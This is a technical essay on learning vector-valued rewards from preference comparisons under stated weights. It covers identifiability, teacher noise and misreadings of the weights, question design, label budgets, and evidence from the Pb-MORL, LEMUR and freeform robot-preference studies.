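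The answers determine less about the reward when the segments vary too little. Suppose every segment starts on the same slip road and ends at the same exit, both in the right-hand lane. The learner could add a point of safety whenever the car moves into the right-hand lane and subtract one whenever it leaves. Without discounting, these changes cancel over a whole segment, so the answers can't rule them out.

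Changes of this kind are called potential shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ changes by γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). Over a segment of *H* steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γ^H Φ(*s*_H) − Φ(*s*₀). If two segments share their first and last states, this remainder is the same for both and drops out of **D**. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete, unending trajectories determine a single reward except for two kinds of change, which are potential shaping with the same potential in all starting states and any change to the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. A vector-valued reward can have a different potential for each objective.

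In the fruit-tree task of Mu and colleagues, the agent walks from the root of a binary tree to a leaf, where it receives six nutrients. Each segment is a complete six-step walk. The learner can find out how much protein a walk yields relative to other walks, but not at which step the protein arrives. It could credit the protein at an earlier fork and correct the amount later.

Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, as Ng and others proved in 1999. This holds at every weighting, because a weighted sum of potentials is itself a potential. The guarantee requires the same discount in reward fitting and policy training. LEMUR fits rewards without a discount but trains policies on discounted returns, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it. However, LEMUR's segments start and end in many different states, so its fitted rewards can contain little potential shaping.

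### A teacher who makes no mistakes

These results all depend on the teacher making errors. If a Bradley-Terry teacher prefers A 62% of the time, the learner can infer from that frequency how large A's advantage is. A perfect teacher, such as the scripted teacher used by Mu and colleagues, gives only the sign of **w**·**D**. Skalse and colleagues observe that the right kind of noisy teacher is therefore more informative than a perfect one.

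With a single reward, comparisons can leave out information needed to choose the best policy. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10. In some environments, error-free comparisons would fit values of 0, 9 and 10 equally well, because the order is the same. But an overtaking manoeuvre with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes is worth 5 on average, so it is better than a certain middle outcome worth 1 and worse than one worth 9. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons are in general not enough to find the best policy when outcomes involve chance.

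Stated weights recover much of what is missing. For a conflicting pair, the preference switches where *w*₁*D*₁ + (1 − *w*₁)*D*₂ = 0. If A is faster and less safe, so that *D*₁ is positive and *D*₂ negative, this gives

*w*₁ = |*D*₂| / (|*D*₁| + |*D*₂|).

In the running example, this flip point is 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. Like a tie, it gives the exchange rate between the objectives for this pair, although the teacher never states one.

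If the two weightings nearest the flip give speed weights of 0.30 and 0.38, the gain in speed is between 1.6 and 2.3 times the loss in safety. With three objectives, the flip points of a conflicting pair form a line across the triangle of weightings, and any two points on the line determine the ratios between all three differences.

A flip point does not show whether **D** is (2, −1) or (20, −10). Comparisons with a third segment determine the size of **D**, except for one scale that all pairs share. Let segment C be a very cautious stretch of driving with a return of (0, 4).

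| Pair | True difference | Speed weight at the flip |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (2, −1) | 1/3 |
| B and C | (1, −2) | 2/3 |
| A and C | (3, −3) | 1/2 |

The first two flip points imply that A − B is some multiple *a* of (2, −1) and B − C is some multiple *b* of (1, −2). Adding them gives A − C = (2*a* + *b*, −*a* − 2*b*). The third flip point requires the gain in speed to equal the loss in safety, so 2*a* + *b* = *a* + 2*b*, which gives *a* = *b*. The three returns form a triangle. Each flip point gives the direction of one side, so together they fix the triangle's shape but not its size. The unknown size does not matter because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best at any weighting.

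The argument applies only to conflicting pairs, in which each segment is better on one objective. If A is better than B on both objectives, a perfect teacher prefers A at every weighting, so the ten answers that Mu and colleagues collect about the pair contain no more information than one. The learner can then work out the size of A's advantage only indirectly, from comparisons with other segments that conflict with both A and B. A Bradley-Terry teacher's answers at different weights would still be informative, since a difference of (2, 1) gives log-odds of 1.5 at equal weights and 1.2 at (0.2, 0.8).

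The weightings also have to mix the objectives. Mu and colleagues prove that preferences at the unit weights, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), are enough to find every Pareto optimal policy. That is plausible, because a policy that wins each of these single-objective comparisons is better on every objective. But a perfect teacher who answers only "Which is faster?" and "Which is safer?" never weighs a gain in speed against a loss in safety, so multiplying the learned safety reward by ten would fit all the answers equally well. It would also make the car far more cautious for a user who asks for equal weights.

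### What a weight means

If the teacher answers at mixed weights, that factor of ten can no longer be chosen freely, and the scale of each objective depends on how the teacher interpreted the weights. Multiplying an objective by a number and dividing its weight by the same number leaves **w**·**D** unchanged. In the running example, the finer safety scale produced a tie at equal weights. The weights should have changed with the scale to (0.5, 0.25), or (2/3, 1/3) when rescaled to sum to one, and A would still have won.

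The highway task of Mu and colleagues shows how far a programmer's units can be from everyday expectations. At each step, the speed reward runs from 0 at the lowest permitted speed to 1 at the highest, and a collision gives a reward of −1. Three steps cover about five seconds, so at equal weights, driving at the highest speed instead of the lowest for less than two seconds makes up for a crash. The scripted teacher applies this trade-off without difficulty, but a person who hears that speed and avoiding collisions "count equally" would surely understand something different.

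A learner trained on a person's answers would recover rewards in that person's units. If the person regards a crash as a thousand times worse than a slow step, the learned collision penalty will be about a thousand times the speed reward, and "equal weights" will mean what the person meant by it. This is arguably better than recovering the programmer's units, but it works only if the user who later sets the weights understands them the same way. An operator who thinks in the programmer's units and raises the safety weight to 0.9 would get a car that hardly moves.

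### When the teacher reads the weights differently

Differences in units are a special case. Suppose that a teacher who receives **w** actually judges by *C***w**, where *C* is a fixed matrix. The log-odds are then

(*C***w**)·**D** = **w**·(*C*ᵀ**D**),

where *C*ᵀ is *C* with its rows and columns exchanged. The answers look exactly like those of a teacher who reads the weights literally and whose reward is *C*ᵀ**r**. With spanning weights, the learner therefore recovers *C*ᵀ**r**, and no question of this type can reveal the substitution.

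A cautious teacher, for example, might start from equal weights and move only 60% of the way to the stated ones. This teacher judges by (0.8, 0.2) when given (1, 0) and by (0.2, 0.8) when given (0, 1). The learned difference for the running pair is then (1.4, −0.4) instead of (2, −1).

| Stated weights | Weights the teacher uses | Log-odds from true **D** | Log-odds from learned **D** |
|---|---|---|---|
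| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.32, 0.68) | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The learned reward predicts this teacher's answers perfectly, and a policy trained on it at any stated weighting does what the teacher would want at that weighting. That is enough for many purposes, but the component labelled "speed" is four parts speed and one part safety. Such mixed components would mislead the robot owner in Hayes and colleagues' example, who needs to tell a misjudged risk from a wrong weight. The range of policies is also narrower, since no stated weighting produces a car that ignores safety, because this teacher never judged by such a weighting.

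Drago and colleagues prove a closely related identity for their method, which can shrink the learned differences between objectives by an unknown factor. Using the shrunken reward at some weights is the same as using the true reward at weights closer to equal. With two objectives, the resulting policies are still on the Pareto front but may cover only the middle of it. A factor of 0.6 gives exactly the numbers in the table.

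In an extreme case, the teacher ignores the stated weights and always judges by the same private weighting. The learner then learns the same reward for every objective. This failure, at least, is easy to detect. If the learned speed and safety rewards are nearly identical, the weights probably had no effect on the answers.

If the teacher does not read the weights linearly, generally no vector-valued reward fits all the answers. Suppose a teacher exaggerates differences by squaring the weights and rescaling them to sum to one, so that (0.2, 0.8) becomes about (0.06, 0.94). From questions at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the learner would still infer a difference of (2, −1), but from questions at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) it would infer about (2.7, −1.7). Each set of answers fits perfectly on its own, because two different weightings give two independent equations in two unknowns. The contradiction appears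 only when the learner combines the sets. With *m* objectives, testing whether the teacher reads weights linearly therefore takes at least *m* + 1 weightings of one pair.

Log-odds can also fail to be linear in the weights when the teacher reads the weights perfectly but does not judge by summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best the agent could have done. A driver who makes the best of heavy traffic may then be judged better than one who dawdles on an empty road, even if the second driver collects more reward. For a single objective, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites a 2024 proof that fitting summed rewards to regret-based answers recovers a version of the optimal advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than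 the best one available. An agent that maximises this function still behaves well.

That reassurance does not hold for stated weights, because the best available behaviour depends on the weights. Suppose the car can earn (10, 0) by racing or (0, 10) by crawling from its starting state. The best weighted return is then 10 at weights (1, 0), 10 at (0, 1), and only 5 at equal weights. A fixed vector that gives 10 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be (10, 10), which also gives 10 at equal weights. If two segments start in different states, these best returns enter the comparison and generally do not cancel. A teacher who judges by regret therefore gives answers that no single vector-valued reward can reproduce at every weighting. This is again a derivation, and the size of the error in a realistic task seems to be unknown.

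### What the result assumes

The recovery of a vector-valued reward from stated weights rests on five assumptions.

- *The teacher's score is linear.* It has to be a weighted sum of objectives, each of which is a sum over steps. Someone who rejects any segment with a crash, whatever the weights, breaks this assumption, as does a teacher who judges by regret. The learner then gets a compromise that depends on which weights and segments the questions happened to use.
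- *The teacher reads the weights in one stable way.* A fixed linear misreading still gives correct predictions. A reading that drifts does not. If the teacher of the running example starts to count safety double halfway through the session, the pooled answers give a difference of about (1.9, −1.4), which describes neither half. Pooling two teachers with different readings has the same effect.
- *The noise level is the same for all objectives and weights.* Suppose the teacher is twice as decisive at equal weights, with log-odds of 1 instead of 0.5, perhaps because the sum is easier. The two equations then give (3.3, −1.3), and the predicted flip point moves from 0.33 to 0.29. The teacher's observed flip point does not move, because the log-odds there are zero at any noise level. A noise level that is merely unknown, but constant, changes only the common scale of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues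 stress that their results depend on the exact form of the noise, so a teacher whose errors follow some other pattern may reveal less about the sizes of the rewards.
- *The weights span all the objectives.* If a third objective, comfort, always has the same weight as speed, the answers determine only the sum of the speed and comfort rewards. A user who later wants a fast and uncomfortable ride would get an arbitrary result.
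- *The segments vary enough.* They have to differ in every feature that affects the reward, and in length or in whether they contain the end of an episode if the constants matter. If every crash in the data happens at top speed, the learner can't tell whether the safety reward should penalise crashing or driving fast. With a perfect teacher, the data must also contain conflicting pairs, or the exchange rates between the objectives stay open.

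## Which weights and which segments should the teacher be asked about?

When the number of answers is limited, the precision of the learned rewards depends on which questions the teacher gets.

### How far apart should the weights be?

Suppose a Bradley-Terry teacher judges a pair many times at weights (0.5 + *e*, 0.5 − *e*) and equally often at (0.5 − *e*, 0.5 + *e*). The two log-odds are

*z*₁ = ½(*D*₁ + *D*₂) + *e*(*D*₁ − *D*₂)

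*z*₂ = ½(*D*₁ + *D*₂) − *e*(*D*₁ − *D*₂).

Adding them gives *D*₁ + *D*₂ = *z*₁ + *z*₂. Subtracting them gives *D*₁ − *D*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/2*e*.

The learner estimates the log-odds from a finite number of answers. If each estimate has an independent error of typical size *s*, their sum and difference each have an error of √2 *s*. The error in *D*₁ + *D*₂ is therefore √2 *s*, whatever the value of *e*. The error in *D*₁ − *D*₂ is √2 *s*/(2*e*) = *s*/(√2 *e*), which grows as the weights move closer together.

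This error is 1.4*s* at *e* = 0.5, where the teacher judges one objective at a time, and 14*s* at *e* = 0.05. Because *s* falls with the square root of the number of answers, offsetting this tenfold increase takes about a hundred times as many answers.

In the running example, **D** is (2, −1), so *D*₁ − *D*₂ is 3. With a hundred answers at each of the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the learner can estimate this difference to within about 0.4. With a hundred answers at each of (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the error is about 2.9, nearly as large as the difference itself, although the learner can estimate *D*₁ + *D*₂ to within 0.3. The learner would then know fairly well which segment the teacher prefers at equal weights, but almost nothing about how that preference changes with the weights.

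The errors in this example differ by a factor of less than eight, rather than ten, because answers are more informative when the teacher's choices are closer to evenly split. The variance of a log-odds estimated from *n* answers is about 1/(*nP*(1 − *P*)), which is smallest when *P* is 0.5. The teacher picks A 88% of the time at (1, 0) but only 66% of the time at (0.55, 0.45). Getting the same accuracy from the narrow weights would take about sixty times as many answers for this pair.

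Very wide weights can be a disadvantage. If **D** were (8, −4), the teacher would pick B at (1, 0) about once in 3,000 questions, so a hundred answers would probably show only that A is much faster. Weights of (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) would then give a smaller error than either the widest or the narrowest weights above.

### Uniform weights and weights near a profile

The same formula applies to randomly drawn weights if *e* is replaced by the standard deviation of the weight on speed. This lets us compare designs, assuming every answer is equally informative.

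| How the weights are chosen | Standard deviation of the speed weight | Answers needed for equal precision in *D*₁ − *D*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| One objective at a time, half the questions each | 0.50 | 1 |
| Uniformly, as in Pb-MORL | 0.29 | 3 |
| Near the profile (0.6, 0.4), as in LEMUR | 0.09 | 32 |
| 0.45 or 0.55, half the questions each | 0.05 | 100 |

LEMUR draws its weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its centre is the teacher's profile **ω**, and a concentration κ controls the spread. The variance of the weight on objective *i* is

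Var(*w*ᵢ) = ωᵢ(1 − ωᵢ)/(κ + 1).

Adikari and colleagues set κ to 30 in every task. For two objectives and an equal profile, κ = 2 would make the weights uniformly distributed. As κ grows without limit, the weights in every question approach the profile itself, and the method becomes ordinary scalar reward learning.

A large κ is a reasonable choice if the learner only needs to know what this teacher wants. Suppose a Bradley-Terry teacher with profile (0.6, 0.4) answers 260 questions about the running pair, with weights drawn at κ = 30. The learner can estimate the pair's log-odds at the profile to within about 0.13. The error in *D*₁ − *D*₂ is about 1.5, so the error in the log-odds would be almost 0.5 at a speed weight of 0.9. LEMUR never uses the reward that far from the profile, but a user of Pb-MORL might, and would need more widely spread weights.

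Adikari and colleagues give a second reason to choose a smaller κ. A profile obtained from a real person is only approximate, and a wider spread keeps the reward accurate if the person's true profile is nearby. However, a wider spread also relies more on the teacher being linear. If the teacher misreads extreme weights, those answers also distort the estimate at the profile.

The weights vary least for objectives that get little weight. In LEMUR's lunar lander task, both teachers put only 0.05 on the outcome of the landing, and that weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.04, so one answer provides very little information about the landing reward.

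All of this assumes a noisy teacher, but the scripted teachers in both methods' main experiments make no errors. Their answers reveal the exchange rate between speed and safety only when the questions fall on both sides of a flip point, which for the running pair is a speed weight of 1/3. With LEMUR's weights, the teacher with profile (0.6, 0.4) would prefer B about once in 700 questions and the teacher with profile (0.4, 0.6) about once in four, so only the second teacher's answers would help much in locating the flip point.

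### One objective at a time

By the precision formula, the best questions would be "Which is faster?" and "Which is safer?", since no two weight vectors are farther apart than (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are surely also the easiest to answer, because the teacher doesn't have to weigh speed against safety.

Questions that put all the weight on one objective can't reliably establish the exchange rate between objectives. A perfect teacher would give the same answers whatever each objective's scale, and a noisy teacher's answers determine the scales only if the noise is the same for every objective. That seems unlikely for speed and safety, because it is easier to see which of two cars is faster than to judge a safe following distance.

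If the teacher is twice as decisive about speed, the log-odds for the running pair are 4 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1), and the learner concludes that **D** is (4, −1). The predicted preference then flips at a speed weight of 1/5 instead of 1/3. For a user who chooses weights of (0.25, 0.75), A scores 0.25 higher than B under the learned reward but 0.25 lower under the true reward. More single-objective questions can't reveal the mistake, because the learned reward predicts all of their answers perfectly.

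If single-objective answers have determined each reward except for its scale, only *m* − 1 exchange rates are missing for *m* objectives, and a few questions with mixed weights could supply them. With speed and safety, there is one exchange rate. The weight at which the teacher's preference flips on a single conflicting pair would provide it, though using several pairs would be safer. Combining many single-objective questions with a few mixed ones would keep most of the questions easy, but nobody seems to have tried this in this setting.

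### Freeform preferences on a real robot

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) relies only on single-objective questions. The method was used to train a robot arm to plate toast, fold shorts, set a table and put a cube in a chosen bowl. An annotator watches two complete attempts side by side and, for each of several "axes", picks the better one or calls them equal. The axes are objectives in ordinary words, such as speed, smoothness or hygiene. Annotators wrote their own axes for the toast task.

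They argue against asking which attempt is better overall. In one attempt the robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. An annotator who has to name a winner must first decide how much hygiene matters, and the label doesn't record that decision.

Annotators compared 295 pairs of toast attempts and gave more than 1,477 labels along 41 differently worded axes. A single reward model, built on a vision-language model, takes the name of the axis as text and returns a score, so labels for "fast" can also help it learn about "speed". The objectives can also change over time. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, annotators first judged whether each fold happened, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. Stating a weight for every objective would be awkward when the list is this long and can change.

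The robot succeeded in 75% of attempts on average over the four tasks. The best alternative, which imitated demonstrations and successful attempts, reached 37%. Training on overall preferences reached 34%, even with many more pairs of videos to make the number of labels similar. The gap was especially large for toast, at 70% against 10%. Torne and colleagues ran only 20 attempts per task for each method, so the figures for single tasks are rough, but a difference this large in the average is hard to attribute to chance.

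These results are good evidence that asking about separate objectives works better than asking a vague question about overall quality. They don't show that it works better than asking for comparisons under stated weights, because the annotators who gave overall preferences weren't given any weights.

The method also avoids the exchange-rate problem without solving it. Torne and colleagues standardise each axis by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. A user then asks the policy for target scores, such as 1.2 for speed and 2 for hygiene, and never sets weights. If someone did weight the standardised scores, the exchange rate would come from the dataset's standard deviations. Suppose speed returns in a driving dataset have a standard deviation of 2 and safety returns one of 0.5. The running pair's difference of (2, −1) becomes (1, −2), and its flip point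 moves from 1/3 to 2/3. At equal weights the score now favours B, although no teacher expressed that preference. The flip point would change again in a dataset with more varied safety returns.

One of their comparisons did combine the axes, training a policy by regression weighted by the average score. The policy succeeded in 18% of attempts at a simulated task of placing two objects in the right boxes, against 84% for the full method. Averaging may explain part of the gap, but the comparison also changed how the policy was trained, so it cannot isolate the cause.

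### Several answers from one viewing

Torne and colleagues found that collecting labels along several axes was about 1.85 times faster per label than collecting a single overall preference per pair. They attribute this to the annotator watching the two videos once and then giving several answers.

Pb-MORL could make a similar saving, because its teacher judges each pair at ten weightings, but the saving is limited. If annotators gave five labels per pair, roughly the toast figure, and each label took equally long, a speed-up of 1.85 implies that viewing took a little under three-fifths of the time for a single question. Ten labels per pair would raise the speed-up only to about 2.1, and no number of labels could raise it above 2.4. After the first few weightings, a new pair takes little more time than another question about the old one, and the learner usually gains more information from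 it.

Theory also suggests that the value of several answers depends on what they are used for. In *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study a learner who samples noisy rewards to find the best of several options. They compare samples that reveal all *M* objectives with samples that reveal only one. Revealing all of them cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of between 1 and *M*. In their examples, there is no gain when the first objective alone decides the ranking, and the gain is the full factor of *M* when the learner needs the Pareto optimal options and the gaps on all objectives are equal. These results apply to preference learning only by analogy, because the learner observes rewards directly and all *M* rewards count as one sample. Counting them this way is fair only if most of the teacher's effort goes into watching the clips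 rather than answering.

### Searching for a flip point

Ten uniformly drawn weightings locate the running pair's flip point only roughly, because the nearest weightings on either side of it are about 0.18 apart on average. A learner could do much better by asking at the midpoint of the range where the flip could lie, discarding the half that the answer rules out, and repeating.

| Speed weight in the question | Correct answer | Remaining range for the flip | Chance that a Bradley-Terry teacher answers correctly |
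|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0 to 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | B | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.375 | A | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.53 |
| 0.3125 | B | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 0.52 |
| 0.34375 | A | 0.3125 to 0.34375 | 0.51 |

Five correct answers show that the gain in speed is between 1.9 and 2.2 times the loss in safety. Ten would determine the ratio to within one per cent.

A single wrong answer makes the search discard the half that contains the flip, and a teacher who answers one question in ten wrongly gets five in a row right only 59% of the time. If the teacher wrongly prefers B in the first question and answers correctly from then on, every later answer is "A", and the search closes in on 0.5. The learner would then conclude that speed and safety trade one for one. A long run of identical answers is a warning sign, and repeating the question just before the run would probably expose the error.

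The search works much worse with a Bradley-Terry teacher, because the questions become harder as the search succeeds. The chance of getting all five answers right is about 5%, barely better than the 3% from tossing a coin. Repeating questions helps only at first, because a majority vote that is right 95% of the time takes about 40 answers at a speed weight of 0.5 but about 700 at 0.375.

With such a teacher, it is better for the learner to spread its questions over many weightings and fit a line to the log-odds, as the reward model in effect does, than to search for the flip. For the running pair, 200 answers at uniformly spread weights would locate the flip to within about 0.06. Searching by halving suits a scripted teacher or a very consistent person.

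### Which pairs are worth asking about

A perfect teacher's answers about a pair change with the weights only if the pair conflicts, meaning that some objectives favour one segment and some the other. If each objective is equally likely to favour either segment, independently of the others, half of all pairs conflict when there are two objectives, and 31 out of 32 when there are six. A Pb-MORL session collects ten labels for each of 300 pairs, so with two objectives about 150 pairs would have nine redundant labels each, or 1,350 of the 3,000 labels.

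The learner could first screen each pair with two single-objective questions, asking which segment is faster and which is safer, and continue only if the answers differ. Screening 300 pairs takes 600 questions, and locating the flip point with five halvings for each of the 150 conflicting pairs takes another 750. That makes 1,350 questions, less than half of Pb-MORL's 3,000, and the flip points would be several times more precise. But this calculation holds only for a teacher who makes no mistakes.

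Adikari and colleagues tested a more common kind of selection on their simulated running robot. Their sampler drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept the ones the reward model was most uncertain about. Returns were consistently but only slightly higher than with random pairs, which LEMUR uses by default.

This modest gain provides little evidence about how to choose the weights, since LEMUR chooses the pair and the weights separately. The model's uncertainty about a pair depends on the stated weights and is greatest where the model predicts that the preference flips. A sampler that chose the pair and the weights together would behave somewhat like the halving search and might gain more from a scripted teacher. With a noisy teacher, it could waste questions on near-ties that the model already predicts well.

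Segment length made a larger difference. Adikari and colleagues compared segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step, allowing 300 questions per teacher (probably per session, since that is their usual setting for this robot). Agents trained on the shorter segments learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, while those trained on 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving. The researchers conclude that how much behaviour a question covers matters more than which segments it shows.

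The conclusion is less certain for human teachers. A scripted teacher adds up fifty rewards as accurately as one, whereas people judge long segments less reliably. But Torne and colleagues chose complete attempts because short clips from different stages of a task are hard to compare. The best length for a person probably depends on the task, and experiments with a scripted teacher cannot determine it.

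### How many answers

Mu and colleagues train Pb-MORL for a million steps, with a session of 3,000 questions every 500 iterations. If an iteration is one step, this makes 2,000 sessions and six million labels. A person who took three to five seconds per label, as in the 2017 experiments, would need 5,000 to 8,300 hours, or several years of full-time work.

The figure of six million is uncertain because each iteration of their algorithm loops over environment steps, and they don't give the length of that loop. With a hundred steps per iteration, there would be 20 sessions and 60,000 labels, which would still take a person 50 to 83 hours. Their highway agent trains for only 200,000 steps, so it would need a fifth as many labels in either case.

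LEMUR's budgets are far smaller. On the running robot, Adikari and colleagues varied the number of questions per teacher from 260 to 5,200, with a default of 3,900. Agents trained with more questions learned faster and performed better in the end, but 260 questions were enough to produce policies that the paper calls adequate on both objectives. At the 2017 pace, 260 answers would take 13 to 22 minutes, and 3,900 would take 3 to 5.5 hours.

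The two methods' budgets are not directly comparable. Pb-MORL needs a reward that works at every weighting, for up to six objectives. LEMUR's reward only has to be accurate near each profile, and the running robot has only two objectives. Even so, Pb-MORL's original budget looks much larger than necessary. When Adikari and colleagues trained a version of Pb-MORL on exactly the labels that LEMUR received, it still learned useful policies, although these were mostly worse than LEMUR's.

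They also ran a small test with human teachers, who were also authors on the paper. Each answered 200 questions about 50-step clips of the running robot, in eight sessions of 25. This took each teacher less than half an hour, or at most nine seconds per question on average, including the time to watch both clips. At that pace, answering all the questions in LEMUR's default budget would take each teacher almost ten hours.

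## Can a person or a model judge by a stated weighting?

Estimates of how many answers a learner needs assume that each answer follows the weights in the question. A scripted teacher meets this condition exactly because it calculates the weighted sum. It is much less clear that people or models can do the same.

### What Mu and colleagues assume

Mu and colleagues make two assumptions about the teacher. The first is that a preference exists for every pair of segments, of any finite length and under any weight vector, and that these preferences have three properties:

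- *Symmetry*: if A is better than B, then B is worse than A.
- *Consistency*: the preference between two runs of behaviour stays the same whenever they occur.
- *Transitivity*: a teacher who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The second assumption is that some teacher can report the preference for any pair under any weights.

The earlier work cited to justify the assumption that a judge can apply stated weights used a single reward and no stated weights. It supports the claim that people can say which of two clips is better, but it doesn't show that they can say which would be better if safety had a weight of 0.6.

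Mu and colleagues concede that people often find it difficult to put all behaviours in a complete order, even though they can compare behaviours on one objective, and that some of the paper's assumptions may not hold in practice. They suggest handling intransitive answers with methods that rank items from pairwise comparisons, and relaxing the second assumption by choosing the questions actively. Well-chosen questions would reduce the number of comparisons the teacher has to make, but they would not help someone who can't apply the weights to the comparisons that remain.

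Transitivity can fail because small differences are hard to see. Suppose a segment M has a return of (2, 1.5), halfway between those of A and B. Under weights of (0.2, 0.8), the correct order is B, M, A, with scores of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4. Now suppose a person watching the videos cannot see a safety difference of less than one point, and picks the faster car when safety looks equal. They prefer A to M and M to B, but B to A, because that safety difference is large enough to see. These preferences form a cycle, so no reward can reproduce all three.

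Both assumptions apply to one weight vector at a time, so neither connects a teacher's answers at (0.4, 0.6) with the same teacher's answers at (0.5, 0.5). A teacher can therefore satisfy both and still misread the weights badly.

### Two misreadings

One teacher looks only at the objective with the largest weight. Another ignores the stated weights and weighs speed and safety equally. Their answers about the pair in the running example are as follows.

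| Stated weights (speed, safety) | A's margin | Correct answer | Teacher who uses only the largest weight | Teacher who ignores the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.4 | A | A | A |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | A | A | A |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | A | B | A |
| (0.2, 0.8) | −0.4 | B | B | A |

At (0.4, 0.6), the largest-weight teacher chooses B because safety has the larger weight and B is safer, but the weighted sum favours A by 0.2. If the weights are uniformly distributed, this teacher answers one in six questions about the pair incorrectly, those where speed's weight is between 1/3 and 1/2.

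That error rate is close to the highest rate in Adikari and colleagues' noise test, which flipped up to 15% of labels at random. Random flips occur at every weighting, so they average out as the learner collects more answers. But the largest-weight teacher's mistakes about this pair are all in the same direction, so more answers only reinforce the wrong estimate that the preference switches at 1/2. The learner would estimate that the gain in speed equals the loss in safety, when the gain is twice the loss.

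The misreading gets worse with more objectives. The fruit-tree task has six, and the largest of six uniformly drawn weights averages 0.41. A teacher who considered only the objective with the largest weight would therefore ignore almost 60% of the total weight on average.

At any one weighting, the largest-weight teacher ranks segments by a single objective, so its answers are symmetric, consistent and transitive. Mu and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer from these properties that the answers come from a true reward, but no vector-valued reward fits this teacher's answers at every weighting. A segment E with a return of (2, 0.5) shows this. The teacher's preferences between A and B and between E and B both flip at 1/2, so the fitted differences must be A − B = *a*(1, −1) and E − B = *b*(1, −1), which gives A − E = (*a* − *b*)(1, −1). But A is better than E on both objectives, so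 the teacher prefers A at every weighting, and no multiple of (1, −1) has a positive weighted sum at every weighting.

An experimenter can't detect this error in a human teacher by checking single answers, because only the teacher knows how much a point of safety is worth. The weights at which the teacher's preferences flip are more revealing. For segments A, B and C from the earlier example, a careful teacher's preferences flip at speed weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/2, depending on the pair, while the largest-weight teacher's flip at 1/2 for every pair.

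With three objectives, three questions about one pair can be enough to show that a teacher is not using a weighted sum. Suppose A is faster and more comfortable than B but less safe, and the weights are for speed, comfort and safety, in that order. A teacher who judges only by the objective with the largest weight prefers A at (0.5, 0.05, 0.45) and at (0.05, 0.5, 0.45), but prefers B halfway between them, at (0.275, 0.275, 0.45), where safety has the largest weight. A weighted sum that favours A at two weightings must also favour A at their average, so no weighted sum gives all three answers. A person who sometimes errs would have to answer each question several times.

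The teacher who ignores the weights misjudges the pair in the running example in a third of questions when the weights are drawn uniformly. As noted earlier, learned rewards that are nearly the same for every objective would show that the teacher is ignoring the weights.

With LEMUR's narrow spread of weights, the misreading is harder to notice but does little harm. A teacher who always judged by the profile (0.6, 0.4) would rarely disagree with a careful one about the running pair, and LEMUR needs the reward only at that profile. In Pb-MORL, the misreading would defeat the method's purpose, because a user could change the weights and see no change in the driving.

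### LEMUR's human teachers

The closest human test is LEMUR's short experiment with two of its authors as teachers. Each teacher had a short written instruction, one to prefer fast forward movement and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. They watched pairs of looping videos side by side in a browser and could not see the true or learned rewards. In each session, the first teacher answered every question before the second began, and the policy then trained for 60,000 steps.

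Policies trained on each teacher's answers alone moved visibly differently. The first teacher's robot took long, bounding strides, and the second's kept to a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR, trained on both teachers' answers, produced a policy that Adikari and colleagues describe as balanced between the two. They present this as a demonstration of feasibility, with teachers who knew the task and the method, and say a larger study with independent participants should follow.

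Neither the account of the experiment nor the appendix on its protocol mentions showing the teachers a numerical weight. Teachers can follow the instruction "Prefer calm, low-effort motion" without deciding how much speed would make up for a given amount of effort. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow an instruction for half an hour and that the learner can use their answers, but not whether they would answer differently at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6).

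The other human experiments described above don't test this either. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors no weights, and Torne and colleagues asked about one axis at a time. So none of these experiments directly supports the assumption that Pb-MORL depends on most.

### What people mean by a weight

Decision analysts have studied a closely related difficulty since the 1970s. They help people choose among options, such as sites for a power plant, by scoring each option on several attributes and adding the weighted scores. As *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* explains, the sum represents someone's preferences only if each weight is proportional to the value of a one-unit change in that attribute's score. People who call an attribute "important" often mean something vaguer.

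*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes a car buyer who puts 0.7 of the weight on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. An analyst rescales each attribute so that the worst of the three cars scores 0 and the best scores 10. The cheapest car then wins with 7 points, against 4.1 and 3 for the others, although it is worst or joint worst on everything else and saves the buyer at most $200. The buyer chose 0.7 for price in general, but the rescaled scores require a weight for the $200 difference between these cars.

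Reducing each weight in proportion to the range its attribute now covers solves the problem. The weight on price falls to 0.18, and the most expensive car wins easily. But people asked for weights don't adjust them enough. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found this with both of the methods they tested for obtaining weights. They measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 when people leave their weights unchanged and 1 when they adjust them fully. According to Monat, the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

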